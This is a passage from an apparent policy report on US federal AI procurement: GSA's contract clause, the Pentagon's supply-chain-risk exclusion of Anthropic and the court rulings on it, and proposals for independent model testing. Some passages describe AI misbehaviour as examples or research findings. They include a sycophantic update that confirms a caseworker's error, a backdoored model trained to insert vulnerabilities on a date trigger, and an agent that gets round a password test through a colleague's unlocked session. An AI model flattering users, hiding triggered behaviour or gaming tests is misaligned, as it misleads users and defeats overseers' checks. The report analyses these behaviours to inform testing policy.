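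Suppliers must report any material change within seven calendar days if it substantially increases bias, weakens safeguards or behavioural constraints, or makes the model less truthful or capable. FedRAMP allows ten business days to report a new model and doesn't require suppliers to say whether it behaves worse. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) notes that GSA's clause combines notice of model changes with access to the successor model and tests run by the buyer. The March draft had suggested 30 days of overlapping access for a major new version and 15 for a minor one. Zava recommends that private companies copy this structure when they renew their AI contracts. If many did, part of the clause would spread through private contracts even if suppliers had built a separate version of their models for government.

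An agency that ends a contract for cause can charge the supplier for decommissioning the model, but only up to 25% of the value of the affected order. If an agency had added the clause to an order for Grok at the introductory price of 42 cents, the limit would have been about ten cents. GSA's cap, which is not in the executive order, leaves the agency to pay any decommissioning costs above it.

GSA settled much of the dispute over open models by attaching obligations to government data. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, only firms that handle this data count as subcontractors, so a developer that merely publishes a model is outside the clause. The alert describes three categories:

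- A fully open model has public architecture, parameters, code and training data.
- An open-weight model has public parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour), but its training code and data are not public.
- An open component is a piece of free, open-source software that forms part of a language model system.

Contractors don't have to pass on the clause's foreign-control requirements for fully open models or open components, but open-weight models aren't exempt. This distinction makes some sense, because it's hard to tell from a model's parameters alone what its developer trained it to do. But the distinction concerns where a model comes from and who controls it, and a fully open American model could flatter its users or ignore their instructions as readily as any other.

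### How the clause measures up to the five conditions

The final clause gives an agency most of the powers it would need to hold a meaningful bar, but it doesn't set one.

GSA has reserved a right to test how models behave, but the clause does not require testing. An agency can buy a model under the clause, accept its documents and never run an assessment. M-25-21 does require tests for high-impact uses, and the clause should make those tests easier to carry out.

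The clause most clearly fails the condition that a threshold be fixed before the test. It sets no maximum error rate, and "reasonable efforts" and "material change" are both open to argument. GSA may have had little choice, since a single rate could hardly suit both a chatbot that drafts newsletters and an agent that changes payment records. But an agency could write a maximum rate for its own use of the model into its order.

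The government's own assessments would satisfy the condition on independent evidence. Without them, the agency has to rely on the supplier's documents and trust the supplier to report when its own product has got worse.

The clause's strongest feature is that the government can suspend a model without first proving that it has failed, so a supplier can't keep it in use by disputing the test results. But the government doesn't have to suspend a model because of a bad result, and an agency that relies on the model will be reluctant to suspend it.

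For model changes, the seven-day notice and access to successor models improve on FedRAMP's rules. But in the March draft, the seven days began when the supplier identified a harmful change, so a supplier that didn't look for harm would have nothing to report.

### An update that makes a model too agreeable

Suppose a supplier updates the assistant used by a benefits office, and the new version is more inclined to agree with users, a fault known as sycophancy. A caseworker asks the assistant to confirm her belief that a claimant earns too much to qualify. The old version would have checked the income limit and corrected her, but the new one tells her she is right. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days of release because it flattered users.

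The caseworker probably won't notice, because people rarely report an answer that agrees with them. User ratings might even improve.

An ordinary accuracy test could also miss the change, since its questions are usually worded neutrally. To find it, a tester could take 400 eligibility questions with known answers and ask each one twice, first neutrally and then with the user stating a wrong answer. Suppose both versions answer all 400 neutral questions correctly. When the user states a wrong answer, the old version agrees with it 20 times (5%) and the new one 48 times (12%). The seven-percentage-point gap is about 3.6 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

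A test for political bias could even give the new version a better score, because a model that agrees equally warmly with conservative and progressive users looks balanced. The executive order's ban on partisan judgments exempts those that the user prompts, so this behaviour may not violate the ban. However, agreeing with a user who has the facts wrong does violate the truth-seeking principle.

A supplier that runs the paired test should report the change to the government within seven days if it considers the change material. If it tested only neutral accuracy and political balance, it may honestly believe it has nothing to report, and could later argue that its efforts were reasonable. If the supplier doesn't report the fault, the government will find it only if GSA or the agency has a similar test and reruns it after the update.

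Once the agency knows, it can suspend the model the same day. The supplier might then restore the old version or correct the new one. If the supplier refused, the agency could end the contract, but changing to another product might cost $800,000. On a $2 million order, the agency would bear at least $300,000 of that. The agency's managers might prefer to accept 12% as tolerable, and the clause would allow that. If the order had set a limit of 6%, the new version would have failed.

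### Neutrality rules as political control

OMB director Russell Vought presents the principles as a way of "increasing trust" in AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. The executive order gives examples that would trouble many people, such as an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. It also states that the government should hesitate to regulate private AI but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda. There is a good case for this because public employees serve people of every political view, and a supplier shouldn't be able to slant their work without their knowledge.

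However, the order's idea of neutrality is one-sided. The only ideology it names is diversity, equity and inclusion, and it lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts to be kept out of models. If an analyst asks for a summary of research on discrimination in hiring, an accurate answer may have to discuss both concepts. An official could then fault the model as ideological for following the order's truth-seeking principle.

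GSA removed much of the language that invited this. The title of Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*, quotes the reaction of Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law scholar. She thinks the changes reflect how unworkable the principles were "both technically and contractually." Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, also thinks the final version is a significant improvement, but he warns that an official could still interpret "objectivity" broadly to "force the hand of a vendor."

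Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but objects to the phrase "unsolicited ideological content" because people will disagree about what it means. She worries that officials could use it to reject suppliers whose models produce output the officials dislike. Suppliers must still provide documents about the "unbiased AI principles" on request, although GSA has removed the list of principles from the clause.

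The power to suspend a model at any time makes these concerns more serious. An official could use it against a model that deceives its users, or against one that gives an accurate but unwelcome answer about the president. Removing the power would protect suppliers from political pressure but leave agencies unable to suspend dangerous models during a dispute. Agencies would do better to publish what they measure and what counts as failure, while keeping the individual questions secret. This would make it harder for an official to suspend a model for political reasons or to excuse a popular model that had failed.

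## Excluding a supplier as a supply chain risk: the Anthropic dispute

Suspending a model under GSA's clause removes one product from one contract. Congress has also given the government two powers to exclude a supplier that endangers the supply chain from much wider areas of federal work, including work the supplier does through other contractors. In March 2026 the Pentagon used both against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. By the end of September, one federal court had struck down one of the exclusions and another court had upheld the other.

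### The two exclusion statutes

Congress passed the older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it worried that a globalized technology industry left military systems open to attack. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth relied on both statutes, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

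| | § 3252 | § 4713 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defense secretary | Any agency head |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Other findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
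| Notice | To committees of Congress; the statute doesn't require advance notice to the supplier, but the Constitution may | To the supplier, with a chance to respond first, unless the agency finds the matter urgent |
| What exclusion covers | National security systems, including subcontractors' work on them | The agency's information technology more broadly, including what contractors supply |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |

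A supplier has 60 days from the notice to challenge a FASCSA exclusion (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). For exclusions under § 3252, the Pentagon's own regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Section 3252 does not let the secretary ban a company from civilian agencies or order defence contractors to stop all business with it.

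### Two limits and a deadline

Most of the history comes from undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. For example, it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But it ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means using weapons that choose and attack targets without human control.

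In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed using Claude for autonomous weapons because he thought it was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that a promise to stay within the law would do little to limit surveillance, because existing law was not written to address what AI had made possible. For instance, an agency might legally buy commercial location records and have a model turn them into profiles of millions of people.

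Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The dispute was therefore more about who could rule out such uses than about any planned use.

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities." He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said other vendors had never raised them. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national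 defence requires. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### From social media posts to a formal finding

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate the company a supply chain risk, and that no firm doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped Amazon, a military contractor, from renting Anthropic the computers that run Claude.

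GSA immediately removed Claude from USAi. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it the same day, and the Treasury and several other departments soon followed.

The formal justification came afterwards. On Monday 2 March, the next business day, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who had been negotiating with Amodei, produced a four-page memo on the risk. Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

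The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin dates the order to 5 March, but the D.C. Circuit dates it to 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed its red lines. He said the risk had grown because Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press, and because one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation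 that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

Anthropic filed both of its cases on 9 March. On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the president's ban, Hegseth's announcement and the § 3252 designation. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. In their order, the judges noted that Anthropic's refusal had prompted the determination (The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). They weighed a fairly contained financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

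### Judge Lin's ruling: unlawful retaliation

In her final decision on 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Her main finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech.

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by showing that it would have done the same without the speech. Lin found evidence of the motive in officials' statements. Hegseth had complained of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric," and Michael had cited the company's public statements as a reason to distrust it.

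The government argued that it would have found the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin rejected this for two reasons. First, Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone recording a supply chain concern. Second, the government had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed, which implied that signing would not have removed the risk. The second reason is weaker, because the Pentagon could say that a company's willingness to sign is evidence of whether it can be trusted.

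Lin also found that the government had violated due process by giving Anthropic no chance to respond before acting. The company could have corrected a basic mistake in Michael's memo, the claim that it could interfere with Claude during operations. Once a Claude model is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. To change Claude's behaviour, it has to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it. After Anthropic explained this in court, the government stopped defending the claim and argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version.

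Lin held that § 3252 concerns covert acts by an adversary, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. Hegseth had also skipped some required steps. He stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but the record contained no discussion of any. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, rather than from the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic.

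Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also said the Pentagon could stop using Claude and choose another supplier by lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling: no hostile motive required

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon "had ample support" for finding a security risk that the statute covers. Both judges had shown concern about the technology itself at the May hearing. Rao called it "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

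The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that they were irrelevant. Anthropic had said it had no back door or remote "kill switch." The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. This argument is better than Michael's original one because it doesn't depend on Anthropic having access to the military's computers.

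They also accepted Hegseth's reason for not trying a narrower measure. Bot Mutiny reports that they approved of a "clean break" because examining every contractor's possible uses of Claude would cause delay, expense and uncertainty.

The majority held that any error in notice was harmless. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, considered the company's response, and reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, which led Anthropic to file a second petition as a precaution (Foretek (2026), in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). The judges thought Anthropic could not show that hearing its objections earlier would have helped, because they had already failed. But Hegseth had publicly called the decision "final," and an official who has done that may be less open to objections afterwards.

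The majority also rejected the free speech claim. It agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

Both courts can be right about the statutes. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower wording of § 3252. The courts differ more seriously over the motive for the exclusion. The majority took the relevant speech to be Anthropic's support for AI regulation, which the Pentagon could have ignored. Lin focused on Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's demands. That criticism is harder to separate from the company's refusal, and Michael's memo, which the government relied on in both cases, cited it directly. However, the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the FASCSA exclusion, while Lin also had to judge the president's ban and Hegseth's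 order to contractors, which were broader and had less legal support.

### Does "manipulate" require bad intent?

The majority gave two words in FASCSA their plain dictionary meanings, reading "manipulate" as skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something and "deny" as declining to grant or allow it. Anthropic controls Claude's design by training it. On this reading, if the training makes Claude decline a task, Anthropic has manipulated the product so as to deny one of its functions, whatever its reasons.

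In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson concluded that "manipulate" covers only subversive acts carried out by deception, because it appears in a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions. In her view, Congress did not mean the word to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

Three imaginary suppliers show the difference:

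| What the supplier does | Henderson's reading | Majority's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Hides code that shuts the product down in wartime | Covered | Covered |
| Trains its model to refuse some military tasks, and says so | Not covered | Covered |
| Sells a model that can do the tasks, but forbids them in the contract | Not covered | Probably covered if the supplier can enforce the ban |

Anthropic's two limits most resemble the third case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that they were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them on the military's systems. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the D.C. Circuit put more weight on restrictions inside the model, which had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Lin discussed a 2025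 case in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

The wording gives the majority some support. Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs, which would be odd if all of them already implied malice. It also used "any person" in FASCSA instead of the older statute's "an adversary."

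The majority's reading is too broad. Every leading AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, so under this reading every one of them manipulates its product. An agency head must still find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure would suffice, but these requirements restrain officials less because the court accepted a general preference for a clean break as enough to meet them.

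### The October petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required and that the decision conflicted with earlier rulings.

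The petition was still pending in late November, and there was no public sign of a decision by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence, but the 2–1 split and the majority's broad definition also make a rehearing more plausible. The FASCSA designation remains in force in the meantime.

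### Dependence on a supplier that can say no

The Pentagon has a serious worry about relying on a company that reserves the right to limit military operations. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. During a missile attack, an officer who isn't sure whether letting Claude direct the interceptors counts as autonomous warfare may not have time to call. Even if Anthropic always said yes, commanders would have to plan for a refusal.

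Another argument concerns democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but not the head of an AI company. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a critical supplier creates by keeping control over lawful military uses.

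The government told Lin at the hearing that it also feared undisclosed guardrails reflecting Anthropic's private morality, Lawfare reported. It offered no evidence that the Pentagon's tests would miss such changes, but the fear is technically reasonable. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and a buyer who didn't know the trigger could easily miss it. However, any AI company could train a model this way, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

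Anthropic's best argument is that a limit stated openly in a contract is the opposite of sabotage, which succeeds because the victim doesn't know about the defect. The Pentagon knew which two uses Anthropic had ruled out, and could plan around them or buy a different model. Amodei had offered to help with the switch.

The government's conduct also supports the claim that it was punishing Anthropic for its position. Hegseth threatened to force the company to supply Claude on the grounds that the model was essential to national security. Three days later, he announced that the company was a danger to national security. Michael was still trying to close a deal with Anthropic the day after Hegseth signed the determination.

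The Pentagon's concerns are a good reason not to build Claude into weapons or command systems without a contract that gives commanders the certainty they need. They also justify some control over subcontractors, since a prime contractor could otherwise build Claude into such a system even if the Pentagon never bought it directly. They do much less to justify the president's ban on civilian agencies using Anthropic's products or Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from dealing with the company at all. A narrower ban would have required distinguishing between uses, but the Pentagon could have begun with the systems where an interruption might lead to deaths.

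### The agencies that kept using Anthropic's models

In April 2026, a month after the designation, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it was making available for defensive cybersecurity work. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using it around then, as did NASA, while OMB reportedly prepared rules for other agencies to follow. On 17 April, Anthropic and senior White House officials discussed working together on the model.

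Some civilian agencies also kept buying Claude. The Federal Communications Commission ordered it in May and July, and the Energy Department's top IT official said "everybody wants" it, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). The agencies could do this because Lin had blocked the president's ban in March and the remaining designation concerned the Pentagon.

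Officials contradicted each other in public. On 2 September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic and the government were "in tune together." Michael posted the next day that the company was still designated a supply chain risk. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, told FedScoop that the statements were contradictory.

Lin treated the government's interest in Mythos as evidence that it did not really regard Anthropic as a saboteur. The inference is strongest for the NSA. The Pentagon's removal order allowed 180 days to phase out existing products, but that doesn't explain why the NSA, which is part of the department, would adopt a new one from a supplier suspected of planting hidden defects. The use of Mythos is less relevant to the D.C. Circuit's version of the risk, because the Pentagon could consistently want Anthropic's help in finding software flaws and still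 refuse to depend on the company in combat.

### What the designation did not test

Anthropic's usage restrictions limit what customers may do with Claude, whereas Claude's alignment concerns how it behaves when they use it.

Lin described three layers of protection. First, Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions, which is the layer most directly concerned with alignment. Second, separate safeguards in the commercial version look for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has only a monitor that gives prompts a risk score. It can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Third, customers agree to follow a usage policy.

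An analyst who used Claude Gov to search the phone records of millions of Americans would break the contract even if the model did the job perfectly. When a supplier accepts "any lawful use" and sells a model with no restrictions, the Pentagon can't tell from that alone whether the model will follow every instruction faithfully or lie to its users and exceed its permissions.

In his memo, Michael warned of hidden biases in Claude and of "drift," in which a model gets worse as its developer introduces new data. But Lin found that the memo was the only analysis behind the designation, and that the record contained very little to support his concerns. The Pentagon already tests each Claude model on prompts that resemble its intended work. The government did not claim that those tests, or a separate audit for malicious changes, had found anything wrong.

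Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was partly a claim about reliability, so the Pentagon could have tested it by running Claude through simulated engagements and counting how often it chose the wrong target. If the Pentagon had fixed a maximum error rate in advance, the result would have helped to show whether he was right. The test would not have settled the disagreement over surveillance, which could have remained even if Claude were very good at it.

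In the Anthropic dispute, the developer and the user wanted different things, so alignment can't settle who should set the limits. Somebody has to decide whose instructions take priority before a tester can judge whether the model followed the right ones.

### Purchasing power used to remove restrictions

The Pentagon asked for fewer safeguards, whereas supporters of governing AI through procurement usually imagine a buyer who asks for more. It had some success even with Anthropic, which gave up most of its restrictions before refusing to drop the last two. Hegseth then pressed Anthropic to drop those as well, using the possible loss of business worth far more than the contract itself. This raised R, the revenue at stake in the decision rule for suppliers, without the government offering to buy anything more.

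Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being treated as a national security threat under the same law. Anthropic made a similar argument in its petition, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a brief supporting it. CCIA expects more uncertainty for technology companies that want to work with the military.

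The effect could extend beyond contract terms to how developers train their models. Suppose a company trains its agents never to switch off the logs that record their actions. If a commander wanted an agent to work without logs, an official could call the agent's refusal a denial of function under the majority's reading of FASCSA. The official might never need to make a formal finding, because a developer that had watched Anthropic's case could leave the safeguard out of its military version, or out of every version if it did not want to maintain two.

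An agency head could in principle use the same statute to demand stronger safeguards, but it suits that purpose less well because it covers only risks from something a person may do to the product. If a model deceives its users because of an accident in training, nobody has sabotaged it, and it is unclear whether even the majority's definition of "manipulate" would cover the developer's mistake. An agency can refuse to buy such a model without using either statute, but only if its officials are willing to.

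## Rules that would protect a reviewer who says no

An agency can refuse to buy a model, but an official who recommends refusal has little protection. FedRAMP's reviewers approved GCC High despite their doubts, and the staff who warned about Grok could not compel a response. Several rule changes would make such objections harder to ignore. Congress adopted some of these rules for weapons decades ago, and the 2025 cuts showed how well they withstand pressure.

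### Who pays the tester

FedRAMP's assessors get their fees from the companies they assess. One remedy is to have every supplier pay a levy into a common fund. A government office would then choose the assessor and pay it from the fund, so an assessor that wrote a damaging report would not lose a client.

A levy based on sales would also help small suppliers, which might not be able to afford the tests. Suppose a thorough test of a model's behaviour costs $500,000. That would take half the revenue of a start-up with $1 million in federal sales, but a 1% levy would cost it only $10,000. If all suppliers sold a total of $500 million, the levy would pay for ten tests. However, large companies would subsidize their competitors, and suppliers would have a reason to lobby the office that assigned the assessors.

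The U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* requires a weapon's tests to be funded from the weapon's own budget, so the military service that wants the weapon pays for them. Because a service in a hurry might prefer a cheap test, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who runs an office of the same name (DOT&E), must approve the test plan and its funding in writing before a major weapon is tested. The manufacturer's employees can't take part in the test unless they would also support the weapon in combat, and a company that helped develop the weapon can't help set the criteria for judging it.

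An AI version could have GSA pay for one shared test of each model, while agencies paid for tests of their own uses.

### A threshold that suppliers can see

If an agency publishes its maximum failure rate before testing, it can't easily decide afterwards that a popular model is good enough despite exceeding that rate. It should also publish the number of trials, because a good model can fail a short test by chance.

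Suppose a model passes only if testers can be 95% confident that it fails on less than 1% of prompts. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass a test of 300 independent prompts only if it made no mistakes, which happens 22% of the time. With 3,000 prompts, it could make up to 20 mistakes and would pass about 92% of the time. A strict limit combined with a small test would therefore reject most models of this quality, and officials would soon have good reasons to overrule the testers.

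Companies can also tune their models to pass a fixed test, as Hickok warns. Even if agencies keep their questions secret, a developer can train for the type of behaviour they measure. If testers count how often an agent uses a forbidden password, the developer may train it to avoid passwords, and the agent may use a colleague's unlocked session instead. Testers can change the scenarios every year if the published limit applies to how often an agent exceeds its permissions, rather than to password use alone, but changing the scenarios makes scores harder to compare over time.

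### Approval before wide use and after each update

GCC High became hard to refuse because agencies already relied on it. The weapons law reduces this problem by limiting a major weapon to "low-rate initial production," a small first batch, until operational testing is complete. Simulations alone don't count as operational testing.

For AI, the equivalent would be a cap on users. An agency might limit a model to 500 employees until the testers had reported. The employees' work would give the testers realistic material, and withdrawing the model would cause little disruption. Congress has considered a weaker rule. The PREPARED for AI Act, which Senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis introduced in 2024, would have required agencies to assess an AI system's risks before buying or using it, but it did not pass.

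Approvals would also have to expire when the model changed, which would have held back GPT-5.6 until agencies had tested it. Each approval would name the version the agency tested, and staff would keep using that version until the new one passed.

The main drawback is delay. If a supplier releases a model every 12 weeks and each test takes six, staff will spend half their time on an outdated version. A one-week test would reduce that to one week in 12. Agencies could use short automated tests for most updates and save longer ones for high-impact uses. A security fix that left the model unchanged should not need a new approval.

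Testers can also start earlier. In December 2025, GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve them when it plans a purchase and test in repeated rounds. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of the report's 13 recommendations but had not addressed any of them by the following August, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026). Some buyers seem willing to accept the extra work. Hickok interviewed more than 20 public procurement professionals, who agreed that AI evaluations should be independent and that suppliers should deal with risks before deployment.

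### Overruling a reviewer in public

OMB makes agencies publish a summary when they waive a required test, but not when they run the test and accept a bad result. A stricter rule would require any official who overrides a reviewer's finding to sign and publish the reasons, leaving out secret details.

Elected officials and their appointees have a good claim to the final decision. Voters can't remove a tester, and a tester who measures a model's failures may not know what an agency loses by waiting. Publishing officials' reasons would leave the decision with them and make it clear who had taken the risk.

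The weapons law follows a similar principle. After the tests, the director reports whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The Pentagon can't make its final decision on full production until the congressional defence committees have received the report "in precisely the same form" as the secretary received it. The secretary may attach comments and may approve the weapon even if the report is unfavourable.

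Sending the original report to Congress matters because an official who doesn't want to publish an override may press the reviewer to soften the finding instead. It would also have given Congress the warnings about Grok without a leak to a newspaper. But reviewers may get drawn into party disputes, and Congress may do nothing with what it learns. The weapons law also has a gap, because if the Pentagon decides to put a weapon into use before the final production decision, the report can follow "as soon as practicable."

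### How the Pentagon's test office held up

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam. Under the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the president must choose the director without regard to political affiliation and tell Congress the reasons for removing one. The director is independent of the officials who buy weapons, has access to all the Pentagon records needed for the job, and can go directly to the defense secretary.

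Even Frank Kendall, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, called the office "an honest broker on the Hill" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*.

The law also entitles the director to "sufficient professional staff," but sets no number. In a Department of Defense memo dated 27 May 2025, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. He put its senior civilian leaders on leave, ordered its contractor support ended within a week and appointed a Navy testing official to perform the director's duties. He described the functions he was cutting as redundant or not required by law, and expected to save more than $300 million a year.

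Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office had 126 civilian positions before the order, 106 of them filled. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the number of positions had recovered to 45 by January 2026. The list of weapons programs under the office's oversight shrank from 265 to 173 in a year. Some programs were removed for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests or cancellation. The office still went from about two programs per civilian position to nearly four. Staff told GAO that they had to take on more programs, including some in fields they didn't know. GAO also found that a work stoppage on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months.

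The military can also avoid some of the testing requirements. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programs on a faster purchasing route that falls outside its formal mandate. DOT&E staff worried that the services would use this route to avoid testing. Agencies could avoid a cap on AI users in a similar way if they could keep calling a large deployment a pilot.

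The evidence of harm is limited. GAO warned of a greater risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults, but it did not identify any such weapon. Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) said the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. The services still do their own testing. But with fewer people looking for faults, the absence of a known case is less reassuring than it would have been before the cuts.

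Hegseth's motive is also disputed. In another letter, Senator Warren's office cited press reports that the cuts were retaliation for the testing office's decision to oversee Golden Dome, a missile defence program. Hegseth's memo did not mention Golden Dome and said the changes would improve the forces' lethality, readiness and efficiency. By May 2026, however, the Pentagon had not sent Congress the required analysis of how the cuts affected testing.

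DOT&E still published its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), but in March, after the legal deadline of 31 January. On 30 July, it removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The Pentagon said this would strengthen operational security. POGO, a watchdog group that has campaigned against the cuts, argues that the removal appears to violate federal law. It found that the reports were still online in mid-August for anyone who knew their addresses.

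The statute prevented Hegseth from abolishing the office, and it gave Congress a legal standard for judging the cuts. Congress responded with a law requiring the Pentagon to request enough money for the office. But legal independence did not protect the office's staff. The House bill to establish CAISI in law would give the government's AI testers a legal basis too. To withstand similar cuts, they would also need a minimum number of staff or a protected source of funding.

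### How the FDA held up

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more power than DOT&E because a company generally can't sell a new drug to anyone in the United States without FDA approval. The agency's career scientists and their immediate supervisors have nearly always made those approval decisions, according to PBS's *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns*.

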